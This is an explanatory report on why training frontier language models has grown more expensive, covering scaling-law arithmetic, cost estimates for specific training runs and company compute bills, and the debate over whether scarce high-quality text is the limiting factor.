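# The rising cost of training frontier AI models, and whether scarce data is the cause

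## How a training run works and how its cost is calculated

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers start with a very large set of adjustable numbers and run an automatic procedure, called training, that changes the numbers a little at a time until the predictions are good. Training the strongest models, which the industry calls frontier models, uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. One such run cost about $100 million in 2023, and developers have since forecast runs costing $10 billion to $100 billion.

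Researchers disagree about what could stop this growth. Some think good text is running short, while others think the limit is computing power or the supply of ideas for using it better. Part of the disagreement arises because people say loosely that data "drives" the cost, which can mean several things given how a run works and what the developer pays for.

### From raw text to a finished model

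Training starts with collecting text. Developers often use Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of billions of web pages, and add books, computer code, scientific papers and Wikipedia. They then strip out menus and boilerplate, filter for quality and remove duplicates, because a model trained on the same passage many times tends to memorise it, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains. A program called a tokenizer splits the remaining text into tokens, the units a language model processes, which are usually words or parts of words. The web text used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

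The first stage, usually by far the largest, is pretraining. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that did come next, and shifts each of the model's adjustable numbers, called parameters, slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. A model's size is its number of parameters, which ranges from millions to over a trillion. The next token in the text serves as the right answer, so nobody has to label the data, and developers can train on trillions of tokens.

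Researchers track progress with a quantity called loss, which falls as the model's predictions improve. They calculate it on text the model has not seen, by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token and averaging the results. A probability of 100% gives a loss of 0, 50% gives about 0.69, and 1% gives about 4.6. No model can average 0, because an unfinished sentence can nearly always continue in more than one way.

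A pretrained model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions, so developers train it further. They train it first on examples of instructions and good responses, and then on people's preferences between pairs of responses. For subjects such as mathematics and programming, they also use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt by checking whether the code runs or the answer is correct, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely.

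Most companies keep the details of their training runs secret, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents how the Allen Institute for AI trained a pair of models. The larger has 32 billion parameters. The team pretrained it on 5.5 trillion tokens, which took 9.5 days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips and then 35 days on 1,024. Two short stages followed, one on selected mathematics, code and question-answering material and the other on long documents. Later training took about nine more days, partly because the team repeated its stages several times to find settings that worked. The whole run occupied a cluster of 1,024 chips for about 56 days, which costs $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes the cost of developing the training recipe on smaller models.

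### Counting the arithmetic

Compute is the amount of calculation a run uses, and the unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. For pretraining there is a rule of thumb that needs only the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D:

C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan and colleagues derive the 6 by counting operations. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working backwards through the model to work out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or 4N, which brings the total to 6N per token. The rule leaves out the work of relating each token to those before it, which is a small share of the total unless the model reads very long passages at once. If a model sends each token through only some of its parameters, N is the number used per token. The rule still works well enough that most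 published estimates of training compute rely on it. For Olmo 3, it gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 10^24 FLOP.

Under the same rule, a fixed compute budget can train either a large model on little data or a small model on a lot of data.

### How much text a bigger model should get

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind to find out. They ranged from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and from 5 billion to over 400 billion tokens. The formula that the team fitted to the results is known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model they built to test it:

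L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining. E is the part of the loss that comes from the unpredictability of language itself, which no amount of training removes. A/N^α is the loss added because the model is too small to capture all the patterns in the text, and it shrinks as parameters are added. B/D^β is the loss added because the model trained on too little text, and it shrinks as tokens are added. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, E, α and β from experiments.

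The best use of a budget is the pair N and D that makes L smallest while 6ND stays equal to C. One percent more parameters costs exactly as much compute as one percent more tokens. At the best point the two must therefore buy the same improvement, for otherwise it would pay to shift compute from one to the other. Written out, this condition is

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

and combining it with C = 6ND gives a model size that grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and a quantity of data that grows as C^(α/(α+β)). The fitted α and β turn out to be close to each other. If they are equal, both powers are one half, and model size and data each grow as the square root of compute. A hundred times the compute then calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. The ratio between the two hardly moves, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) puts it at the customary 20 tokens per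 parameter.

This is the compute-optimal rule. Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the best split in two ways that do not assume the formula. In one, they trained models of fixed sizes in runs of different lengths and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the other, they fixed nine compute budgets, tried many model sizes at each, and found the size with the lowest loss. These two methods gave data exponents of 0.50 and 0.51. Fitting the formula gave 0.54, which would mean that data has to grow slightly faster than the model. A hundredfold rise in compute would then require twelve times as much data, rather than the ten times required if both grew equally. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a re-examination of the original results, reports that other groups have since replicated the roughly equal growth.

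Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that data should grow only as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should build a model 5.5 times larger but use only 80% more text. Developers followed this advice, and several of the largest models up to 2022 were trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of their size. Hoffmann's team attribute the disagreement largely to training schedules. The earlier study used the same schedule for every model, but a model partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than it would if the schedule had been planned to end at that point. To test their own rule, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On an exam covering 57 academic and professional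 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly and Gopher 60.0%. The team acknowledge that this is a single comparison at large scale, and they also saw signs that the best model size grows a little more slowly at high compute than their rule implies.

In practice, many developers train on well over 20 tokens per parameter. Olmo 3 was trained on about 170. A smaller model costs less each time somebody uses it, so a developer may accept a less efficient training run to get one. This is called overtraining, and it requires more text. A run of 10^26 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter uses about 18 trillion tokens. At Olmo 3's ratio, the same compute would train a model a third of the size on about 54 trillion tokens.

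### From arithmetic to dollars

To turn FLOP into money one needs to know how fast the chips work and what they cost by the hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The peak speed is the number of operations per second that the chip could perform if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that a run achieves. The rest is lost to moving data and to chips waiting for each other. Multiplying by 3,600 converts operations per second into operations per hour.

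Take a run of 10^26 FLOP on H100 chips, whose peak is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, at 35% utilisation and $2 an hour. Each chip gets through about 1.25 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. The run therefore needs about 80 million chip-hours and costs about $160 million. At constant prices and utilisation, everything on the bill scales in proportion to compute:

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters, at 20 tokens each | Tokens | Chip-hours | Cost | Chips needed to finish in 100 days |
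|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 0.9 trillion | 18 trillion | 80 million | $160 million | 33,000 |
| 10^27 | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 800 million | $1.6 billion | 330,000 |
| 10^28 | 9.1 trillion | 183 trillion | 8 billion | $16 billion | 3.3 million |

Olmo 3 provides a check on this kind of estimate. Its team reports 41% utilisation, at which the formula gives about 720,000 chip-hours for the main pretraining stage, but the durations they report add up to about 980,000. Crashes, restarts and other engineering trouble account for much of the gap, and average utilisation over the whole stage was roughly 30%. Estimates based on utilisation measured during smooth running will therefore tend to be too low. Denain and Wu assume pretraining utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Across those ranges, the run of 10^26 FLOP could cost between $120 million and $560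 million.

The hourly price also varies. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those prices, the example costs $220 million or $280 million. Newer chips cost more per hour but also do more work in that time. In late November, the implied rental price of Nvidia's B200 was $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, a B200 would have to do about three and a half times as much work per hour as an H100 rented at $2.74 before it saved money. Prices can also fall, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of supply.

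Large developers often own their chips or rent them on private terms, so public rental prices are a poor guide to their costs. An alternative is to calculate amortised cost, which counts only the share of the hardware's value that the run uses up. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* and found that rental prices gave figures about twice as high on average. Buying the hardware outright costs ten to a hundred times the amortised cost, because the chips go on to do other work after the run ends. All of these figures cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. They exclude salaries, as well as the earlier experiments and discarded models, which took most of the research compute at the three companies that Denain and Wu examined.

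The cost of reinforcement learning is calculated in the same way. The model writes its attempts, at about 2N operations per token, and is then trained on them, at 6N. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) estimates the cost of training a small model in roughly this way. Writing text one token at a time also leaves much of a chip idle. Denain and Wu put utilisation in this stage at 5% to 20% in their main text and at 1% to 10% in their appendix, a difference that shows how little outsiders know about it. Under either estimate, a dollar buys much less arithmetic than it does in pretraining.

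### Three meanings of "data drives the cost"

The cost formula does not include the price of text. People often say that data is the reason training is expensive, and they may mean any of three things.

Larger training runs cost more partly because they process more tokens. Under the 6ND formula, doubling the number of tokens (D) for a given model doubles the compute. In the example above, processing a million tokens costs about $9 in chip time. In the 10^28 run it costs about $88, because each token has to pass through a model ten times larger. That run also processes ten times as many tokens, so it costs a hundred times as much in all. The extra money goes to whoever supplies the chips, and it would have to be spent even if data were free and plentiful.

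A different claim is that data itself has become expensive. Developers may have to license archives, pay specialists to write examples, or make synthetic data, which is training data that a model has written or rewritten. These costs are separate from the cost of the final training run. The distinction is less clear for synthetic data, because generating it also takes chips. Denain and Wu count that computation as research compute, outside the final training run.

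Scarce data may also make compute less useful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that compute is growing faster than the supply of high-quality text, and that data has already become the bottleneck. In that case, a developer would pay for more chips because it had run out of text, but the bill would list the extra spending as compute.

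Under the Chinchilla law, a shortage of fresh text raises the compute needed to improve a model. Suppose that the exponents α and β are both 0.35, a typical value, and that a run is at the compute-optimal point, where the penalties for limited model size and limited data are then equal. A developer with plenty of fresh text can cut the combined penalty by a quarter with about five times the compute, by enlarging both the model and the dataset. Without fresh text, the whole cut has to come from a larger model, which takes about seven times the compute. Cutting the combined penalty by half would take about 50 times the compute with enough text. It would be impossible without more text, because the data penalty is already half of the total and a larger model does not reduce it. However, the law assumes that the model sees every token only once, and a developer who runs out of fresh text can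 also train on the same text again.

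## From $100 million to billions: recorded and projected costs

Developers seldom publish their training costs, so most available figures are outsiders' estimates. The usual baseline is *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a summary of their longer study of rental and amortised costs. They estimated the costs of 45 frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest by training compute when released. Costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1), doubling roughly every nine months.

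### Three ways to price a run

Cottier and colleagues prefer to measure amortised cost, and their calculation starts with the purchase price of the chips, servers and network equipment. Older chips lose value because newer ones do more work per dollar. The team set this loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 28% in the first year, so a chip that cost $30,000 would be worth about $21,700 after a year. A 100-day training run starting then would use up about $1,900 of that value. The team add up this loss across all the chips and include the cost of electricity. On average, AI chips account for 44% of the total, the rest of the servers for 29%, the network between them for 17%, and electricity for about a tenth.

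The rental method gives higher costs but almost the same growth rate, 2.6 times a year. This agreement makes the trend more trustworthy than the figure for any one model. Google's models are the hardest to price because Google trains on chips it designs itself, called TPUs, and the team had to estimate what they cost to make. Leaving out the models trained on TPUs raises the growth rate to about three times a year.

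The team also tried to estimate the full development cost, including experiments and staff, of four models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. Hardware made up 47–67% of the total, research and engineering staff 29–49%, and energy 2–6%. Much of the staff cost is pay in company shares. Without it, the staff portion falls to 19–33%.

Staff probably no longer account for so large a share of the cost. The team assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run, based on what was known about a few models from 2020 to 2022. More recent evidence from OpenAI, discussed below, suggests a ratio closer to ten, although that figure covers all of the company's research rather than the development of one model. When experiments use more compute, hardware makes up a larger share of the cost. Epoch AI has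 since broken down the expenses of two Chinese developers that published accounts. Staff made up about 15% of the total at MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and 23% at Z.ai in the first half of that year. Those totals include the cost of serving customers, which lowers the staff share somewhat.

Cottier and colleagues also projected future costs, starting from GPT-4, which was released in March 2023 and had an amortised cost of $40 million. If costs keep growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

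### The record since GPT-4

Epoch AI keeps a table of such estimates, in 2023 dollars. The most expensive training run in it was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The last column here is cost divided by compute.

| Model | Developer | Released | Compute (FLOP) | Amortised cost | Cost per 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | $2 million | $6.5 million |
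| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $40 million | $1.9 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | $30 million | $0.6 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | $50 million | $1.3 million |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | $500 million | $1.0 million |

Grok 4 used about 24 times the compute of GPT-4 and cost about 12 times as much. Better chips made each operation cheaper, but xAI used so many more operations that the total cost still rose. Gemini's low cost per operation is probably due in large part to the TPUs, since the estimate uses their production cost, which excludes a chip seller's profit.

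From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the record cost rose about threefold a year, faster than the long-run trend of 2.4 times a year and close to the rate when TPUs are excluded. But that comparison depends on Grok 4, the only run in the table that cost more than $50 million. The table also has no OpenAI model after GPT-4 and no Claude models, because Epoch lacks the information to estimate their costs.

The record does not seem to have moved much since. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg plots the most expensive run to date using Epoch's data up to July 2026, and puts it at roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. That fits with Grok 4 still being the most expensive. The likelier explanation is that nobody outside the companies has been able to estimate what the 2026 runs cost, though runs may also have stopped getting more expensive.

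Grok 4's estimated cost would be higher if calculated from rental prices. The formula used earlier, with 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, gives $800 million for 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the October 2026 H100 rental price of $2.74 an hour, it gives $1.1 billion. If xAI spent much of that compute on reinforcement learning, where utilisation is lower, the cost would be higher still. Whether any training run in 2025 cost $1 billion therefore depends partly on how the cost is calculated.

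The same ambiguity affects the well-known figure for GPT-4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put its cost at "more than" $100 million, as Fortune (2024) reported, but was vague about what that included. Epoch's estimate is $40 million. Using rental prices would roughly double Epoch's figure, and adding the experiments and salaries behind the model could take it past $100 million. For GPT-3, the cloud company Lambda suggested a cost of over $4.6 million, more than twice Epoch's amortised estimate.

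### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million leaves out

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek stated in a technical report that training its model DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.576 million. Many people compared this with the billions American companies were spending and concluded that those companies were wasting money.

The $5.6 million figure itself is believable. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule then gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, which should cost $5.3 million at 35% utilisation and $2 an hour. DeepSeek's own count of 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining also comes to $5.3 million.

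So V3 was cheap because its training run was small, using less than a sixth of GPT-4's compute. Getting a strong model out of so little compute was an achievement, but the price of that compute was not unusual. For a fair comparison, at the same rental price and utilisation, the final run of Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before V3, would have cost about $61 million, or eleven times as much.

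DeepSeek stated that its figure excluded earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $61 million to buy at an assumed $30,000 each. The share of research compute that other companies use for final runs gives a rough idea of what the experiments cost. If the V3 run made up the same share as final runs did at MiniMax, the research compute behind it would have cost about $25 million. At OpenAI's share, it would have cost $58 million.

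Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar point in a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls, arguing that DeepSeek's total spending as a company was not vastly different from that of American AI laboratories. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter controls on chip sales to China, so he had an interest in making this claim. But he also wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's best models at the time, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which is evidence against a huge gap in cost between single training runs.

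### A year of research compute

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that about $500 million, or 9.6%, paid for the final training runs of released models, including GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

To see whether this was specific to OpenAI, Denain and Wu used the documents that MiniMax and Z.ai published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Both companies disclosed their spending on research compute and had published most of their models, so the cost of each final run could be estimated. Denain and Wu compared a year's spending with the models released in a year that started one quarter later, because a company pays for a model's development some months before releasing it. MiniMax spent $141 million, 22.6% of it on final runs, and Z.ai spent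 $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs.

These percentages are rough. Much of MiniMax's share comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share drops to 12.2%, but that is too low because the total still includes any research that went into them. Z.ai's total covers computing services bought from others and leaves out hardware it owned. The percentages are also shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a carefully prepared final run does.

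A company that follows the leaders would presumably need fewer experiments, because it can copy what has already worked. This holds for MiniMax but not for Z.ai, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies. But if exploration takes most of the money, a follower who learns the results could reproduce a model for much less than the first developer spent, which may partly explain V3's low cost.

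The Information reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, which Epoch AI treats as spending on research compute. If final training runs took between a tenth and a quarter of that, Anthropic's final runs that year cost a total of about $400 million to $1 billion.

OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2025 is not public. The company spent about $34 billion that year, including roughly $19 billion on research and development, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The $19 billion includes salaries, so it is only an upper limit on research compute spending.

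### A company's whole compute bill

Developers also need chips to answer users' requests, which is called inference. Company accounts often combine spending on inference and research, as in Anthropic's "compute and infrastructure" expense. Newspapers sometimes present that expense as the cost of training.

In September 2026, Reuters obtained a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the draft recorded $7.33 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for 2025, about three times the 2024 level. Epoch's earlier estimate was close, at $6.8 billion ($4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for inference).

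The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on October 26. It reported compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Anthropic amended the filing on November 2 to add the third quarter, for which Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, gives $9.863 billion. By that figure, Anthropic spent more on compute in three months than in all of 2025. It spent $433 million in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

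The rise is even steeper when measured by quarter. Subtracting the reported totals gives about $2.0 billion for the third quarter of 2025, $2.9 billion for the fourth and $3.3 billion for the first quarter of 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026.

Some of the latest jump came from higher prices. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic blamed most of its operating loss that quarter on compute bought under short-term commitments, which the company said "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. Sacra puts this short-term compute at $5 billion, about half the quarter's bill. The 76% increase over the second quarter therefore overstates how much more computing Anthropic did.

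OpenAI's bill is larger. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Josh You (2026) finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that, over several years, Anthropic's spending has risen fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Both rates exceed the 2.4-fold annual growth in training-run costs, but the companies' bills also reflect more users and more experiments.

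Newspapers also quote Anthropic's purchase commitments, which are far larger than any of these bills. The commitments were at least $518 billion in the September draft and between $542 billion and $567 billion in the public filing of October 26. Nolan reports $895.4 billion in the amended filing, most of it for compute and infrastructure. These commitments are for future spending, under contracts that in some cases run for as long as 20 years, and the compute will serve customers as well as research.

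### The price of a data centre

Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre, with enough power for a large city, costs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. By comparison, the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost about $800 million to acquire, twenty times the amortised cost of the training run.

Suppose a developer gave an entire new one-gigawatt site to one run for 100 days. If everything on the site lost value at the rate Cottier and colleagues used for chips, the site would lose about $3.4 billion in value during the run, and operating costs would add about $250 million. The real figure would be lower, because buildings and power equipment last longer than chips. By this estimate, a run with an amortised cost of $10 billion would need three such sites for about 100 days, or one for most of a year.

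### Amodei's forecasts

Amodei made the best-known predictions of how much the cost of training runs would rise, and he repeated them with somewhat different dates. Fortune reported his August 2023 predictions, and Cottier and colleagues cite those from spring 2024. He gave the widest range in mid-2024, on a podcast hosted by Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund.

| When he spoke | What he forecast | Known by December 2026 |
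|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Over $1 billion for a model in 2024, perhaps $10 billion by 2025 | No documented run at either level in time |
| Spring 2024 | Close to $1 billion for a run in 2024, up to $10 billion within two years | No documented run at either level in time |
| Mid-2024 | About $100 million for current models, about $1 billion for those in training, $10 billion to $100 billion in 2025, 2026 or perhaps 2027 | $100 million about right, $1 billion apparently late, $10 billion not documented |

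The starting point of $100 million was reasonable. At hardware rental prices, training either GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 405B costs somewhat less than that, and the cost of experiments would make up the difference.

Training costs seem to have reached a billion dollars later than Amodei expected. In 2024, the final runs behind OpenAI's releases cost about $500 million in total, so GPT-4.5 alone must have cost less. Anthropic's own models of that period cost far less than a billion, if Claude 3.5 Sonnet is typical. Grok 4 is the closest documented case, at half a billion dollars amortised or about a billion at rental prices, and it came out a year after Amodei described billion-dollar models as already in training. He could have known of a run that its developer never released or described, which would not appear in anyone's estimates.

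Nobody has documented a $10 billion training run, and company accounts suggest that one is unlikely to have happened yet. Anthropic cannot have done one in 2025, because its entire compute bill was $7.33 billion. If Brockman's comparison is right, OpenAI's bill that year was about $17 billion, and a $10 billion run would have taken more than half of it.

The limits are looser for 2026. Epoch's estimate for Anthropic in 2025 implies that 60% of its compute spending went to research. If that share holds for both companies in 2026, and final runs take between a tenth and a quarter of research spending, Anthropic's final runs in the first nine months would cost between $1.1 billion and $2.8 billion in total, and OpenAI's for the whole year between $3 billion and $7.5 billion. Either company could have paid for a run of over $1 billion, so the projection by Cottier and colleagues has probably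 come true or is about to. A $10 billion run at OpenAI would have needed a third of its research compute, which is possible but would be a large departure from the pattern of 2024. Google, Meta and xAI also train large models, but have no comparable accounts.

The upper end of Amodei's range is much further off. A $100 billion run in 2026 would have cost twice OpenAI's compute bill for the year. Even if that bill triples again in 2027, a $100 billion run that year would account for two thirds of it.

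He spoke of what a model costs to train, and Cottier and colleagues took his billion-dollar figure to mean an amortised cost. On that reading, the first $10 billion run would come in 2028 if costs grow 2.4 to 3 times a year from Grok 4's $500 million. His forecasts look better if he meant the price of the hardware, because these companies now routinely plan clusters that cost tens of billions of dollars, and $38 billion for a one-gigawatt site is well within his range.

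## The argument that each gain needs disproportionately more data

Spending ten times as much on training does not produce a model ten times as good. Many people who build these models attribute this to data. They argue that each further gain requires a multiple of the text already used, and that another internet's worth of text cannot be manufactured the way chips can.

### Why some researchers expect data to run short

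Will DePue's *A Stargate for Data* (2026) makes the fullest recent case. DePue, who has worked at OpenAI, starts from the fact that models improve smoothly when developers enlarge the model and its training data together. He calls the returns "brutally diminishing", but developers accepted them and built exponentially larger clusters and datasets. The clusters can keep growing, but the datasets came from the internet, which he describes as a one-time subsidy because people spent decades digitising and publishing their writing for other reasons. He puts the useful public text at about 300 trillion tokens and thinks good new text appears far too slowly to keep up.

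Reinforcement learning eased the shortage because it uses gradable tasks instead of more text, but DePue thinks hard tasks of this kind are running out too. Training methods may become more data-efficient, but he considers progress on this slow and unpredictable. He adds that even a perfectly efficient learner could not learn what nobody has recorded, such as companies' undocumented procedures. He observes that models are weakest in fields where data is private, expensive or missing. He believes they would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at software engineering if the data covered those fields as well as it covers programming.

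Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, made a similar argument in December 2024, when he accepted an award at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said, according to Dastin (2024), in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*. He said compute was growing but data was not, "because we have but one internet". The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"* adds that he compared training data to fossil fuels. He named three ways progress could continue: models that act as agents, synthetic data, and more computing when a model answers a question.

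*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. If training tokens should grow as the square root of compute, the amount of text needed doubles every year. In Nature's *The AI revolution is running out of data* (Jones, 2024), Pablo Villalobos of Epoch AI estimates that training sets have been more than doubling annually, while usable text has grown by under 10% a year. He adds that ten times as much text would allow only about three years of scaling. This follows from annual doubling, which multiplies the text needed by eight in three years and by sixteen in four.

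In April 2025, OpenAI staff recorded a discussion of how they had trained GPT-4.5. Glenn K. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* quotes them as saying that compute had been the main constraint up to GPT-4, but that they had since become "much more data bound". Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports their estimate that language models were about 100,000 times less efficient than people at learning from data. Their account deserves some weight because they had seen the training runs, but they limited the remark about being data bound to "some aspects of the data" and published no measurements with it.

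Lovelace and colleagues describe a shortage of good text, since text in general is abundant. They point out that developers already respond to this shortage by filtering aggressively, repeating their best material and adding small specialised collections late in training.

### What it takes to halve the data penalty

The Chinchilla law makes "disproportionately more" precise. Its data penalty, the loss due to too little text, is B/D^β. Multiplying the tokens D by k divides the penalty by k^β, so halving it requires

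k = 2^(1/β)

times the tokens. The smaller β is, the more text each halving takes. With the value of 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues printed, k is about 12.

That value turned out to be too low. Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the law in *Chinchilla Scaling*, using the results of 245 training runs recovered from a chart in the original paper. They excluded five runs with very little data per parameter, which the formula fitted badly, and obtained a β of 0.366. At that value, halving the data penalty takes about 6.7 times as many tokens.

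The original estimate was off mainly because the software searching for the best constants stopped too early, as one of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed. Rounding the fitted value from 0.2849 to 0.28 made it worse, raising the data penalty by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refitted ones imply about 20, the ratio that Hoffmann's team used to train Chinchilla and that their other two methods supported.

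A better model needs more parameters as well as more text. At the compute-optimal point the data penalty and the size penalty stay in a fixed proportion, so halving their sum means halving each of them. Compute depends on parameters times tokens, which means that the two multiples have to be multiplied together:

| Fit | α | β | Tokens to halve the data penalty | Parameters to halve the size penalty | Compute to halve both |
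|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 0.34 | 0.28 | 11.9 times | 7.7 times | 91 times |
| Original, unrounded | 0.339 | 0.285 | 11.4 times | 7.7 times | 88 times |
| Refit | 0.348 | 0.366 | 6.7 times | 7.3 times | 49 times |
| Refit with the five runs restored | 0.345 | 0.452 | 4.6 times | 7.5 times | 35 times |

### What a halving costs

The 10^26 FLOP run priced earlier cost $160 million and used 18 trillion tokens. Using the refitted exponents, and assuming chip prices and algorithms stay the same, halving its combined penalty would take about $7.8 billion and 120 trillion tokens. Halving it again would take $380 billion and 800 trillion tokens, which is well over twice the amount of public text that DePue thinks is useful.

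As the earlier examples showed, a hundredfold increase in spending pays for only about ten times as many tokens. On the refit, that increase cuts the combined penalty by 56%.

Halving the reducible part of the loss lowers the total only slightly. With the refitted constants, the formula predicts a loss of about 1.88 for the 10^26 run, of which 1.82 is irreducible. Halving the remaining 0.06 brings the loss to about 1.85, which is equivalent to raising the probability given to the correct token from 15.3% to 15.7%. Doing so adds more than $7 billion to the cost of the run.

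All these figures extrapolate a long way. The largest fixed-compute experiment that Hoffmann's team ran used 3 × 10^21 FLOP, about 30,000 times less than the run in the example. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined how much such extrapolations can vary. They applied the usual fitting procedure to four sets of training results, including the one recovered from the Chinchilla chart. Then they searched for other constants that fitted the same results at least as well, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest run. The resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

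Some of that spread comes from imprecise fitting, because the usual procedure missed the best possible fit by between 2% and 180%. Better fitting does not always remove the spread, since two curves within 1% of the best fit in an artificial example still differed 75-fold. The "49 times" in the table is therefore one plausible value from a wide range. Diminishing returns hold across the whole range, but partly because every curve Mlodozeniec and Frei considered has the form of the Chinchilla law, which assumes diminishing returns.

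### The same arithmetic applies to model size

The same derivation applies to model size, since the size penalty, A/N^α, has the same form and shrinks about as slowly. Data looked like the worse problem in the original fit, because halving its penalty took over 11 times the tokens, while halving the size penalty took under 8 times the parameters. In the refit, model size needs the slightly larger multiple. The original exponents suggested that data has unusually poor returns largely because the fitting software stopped too early.

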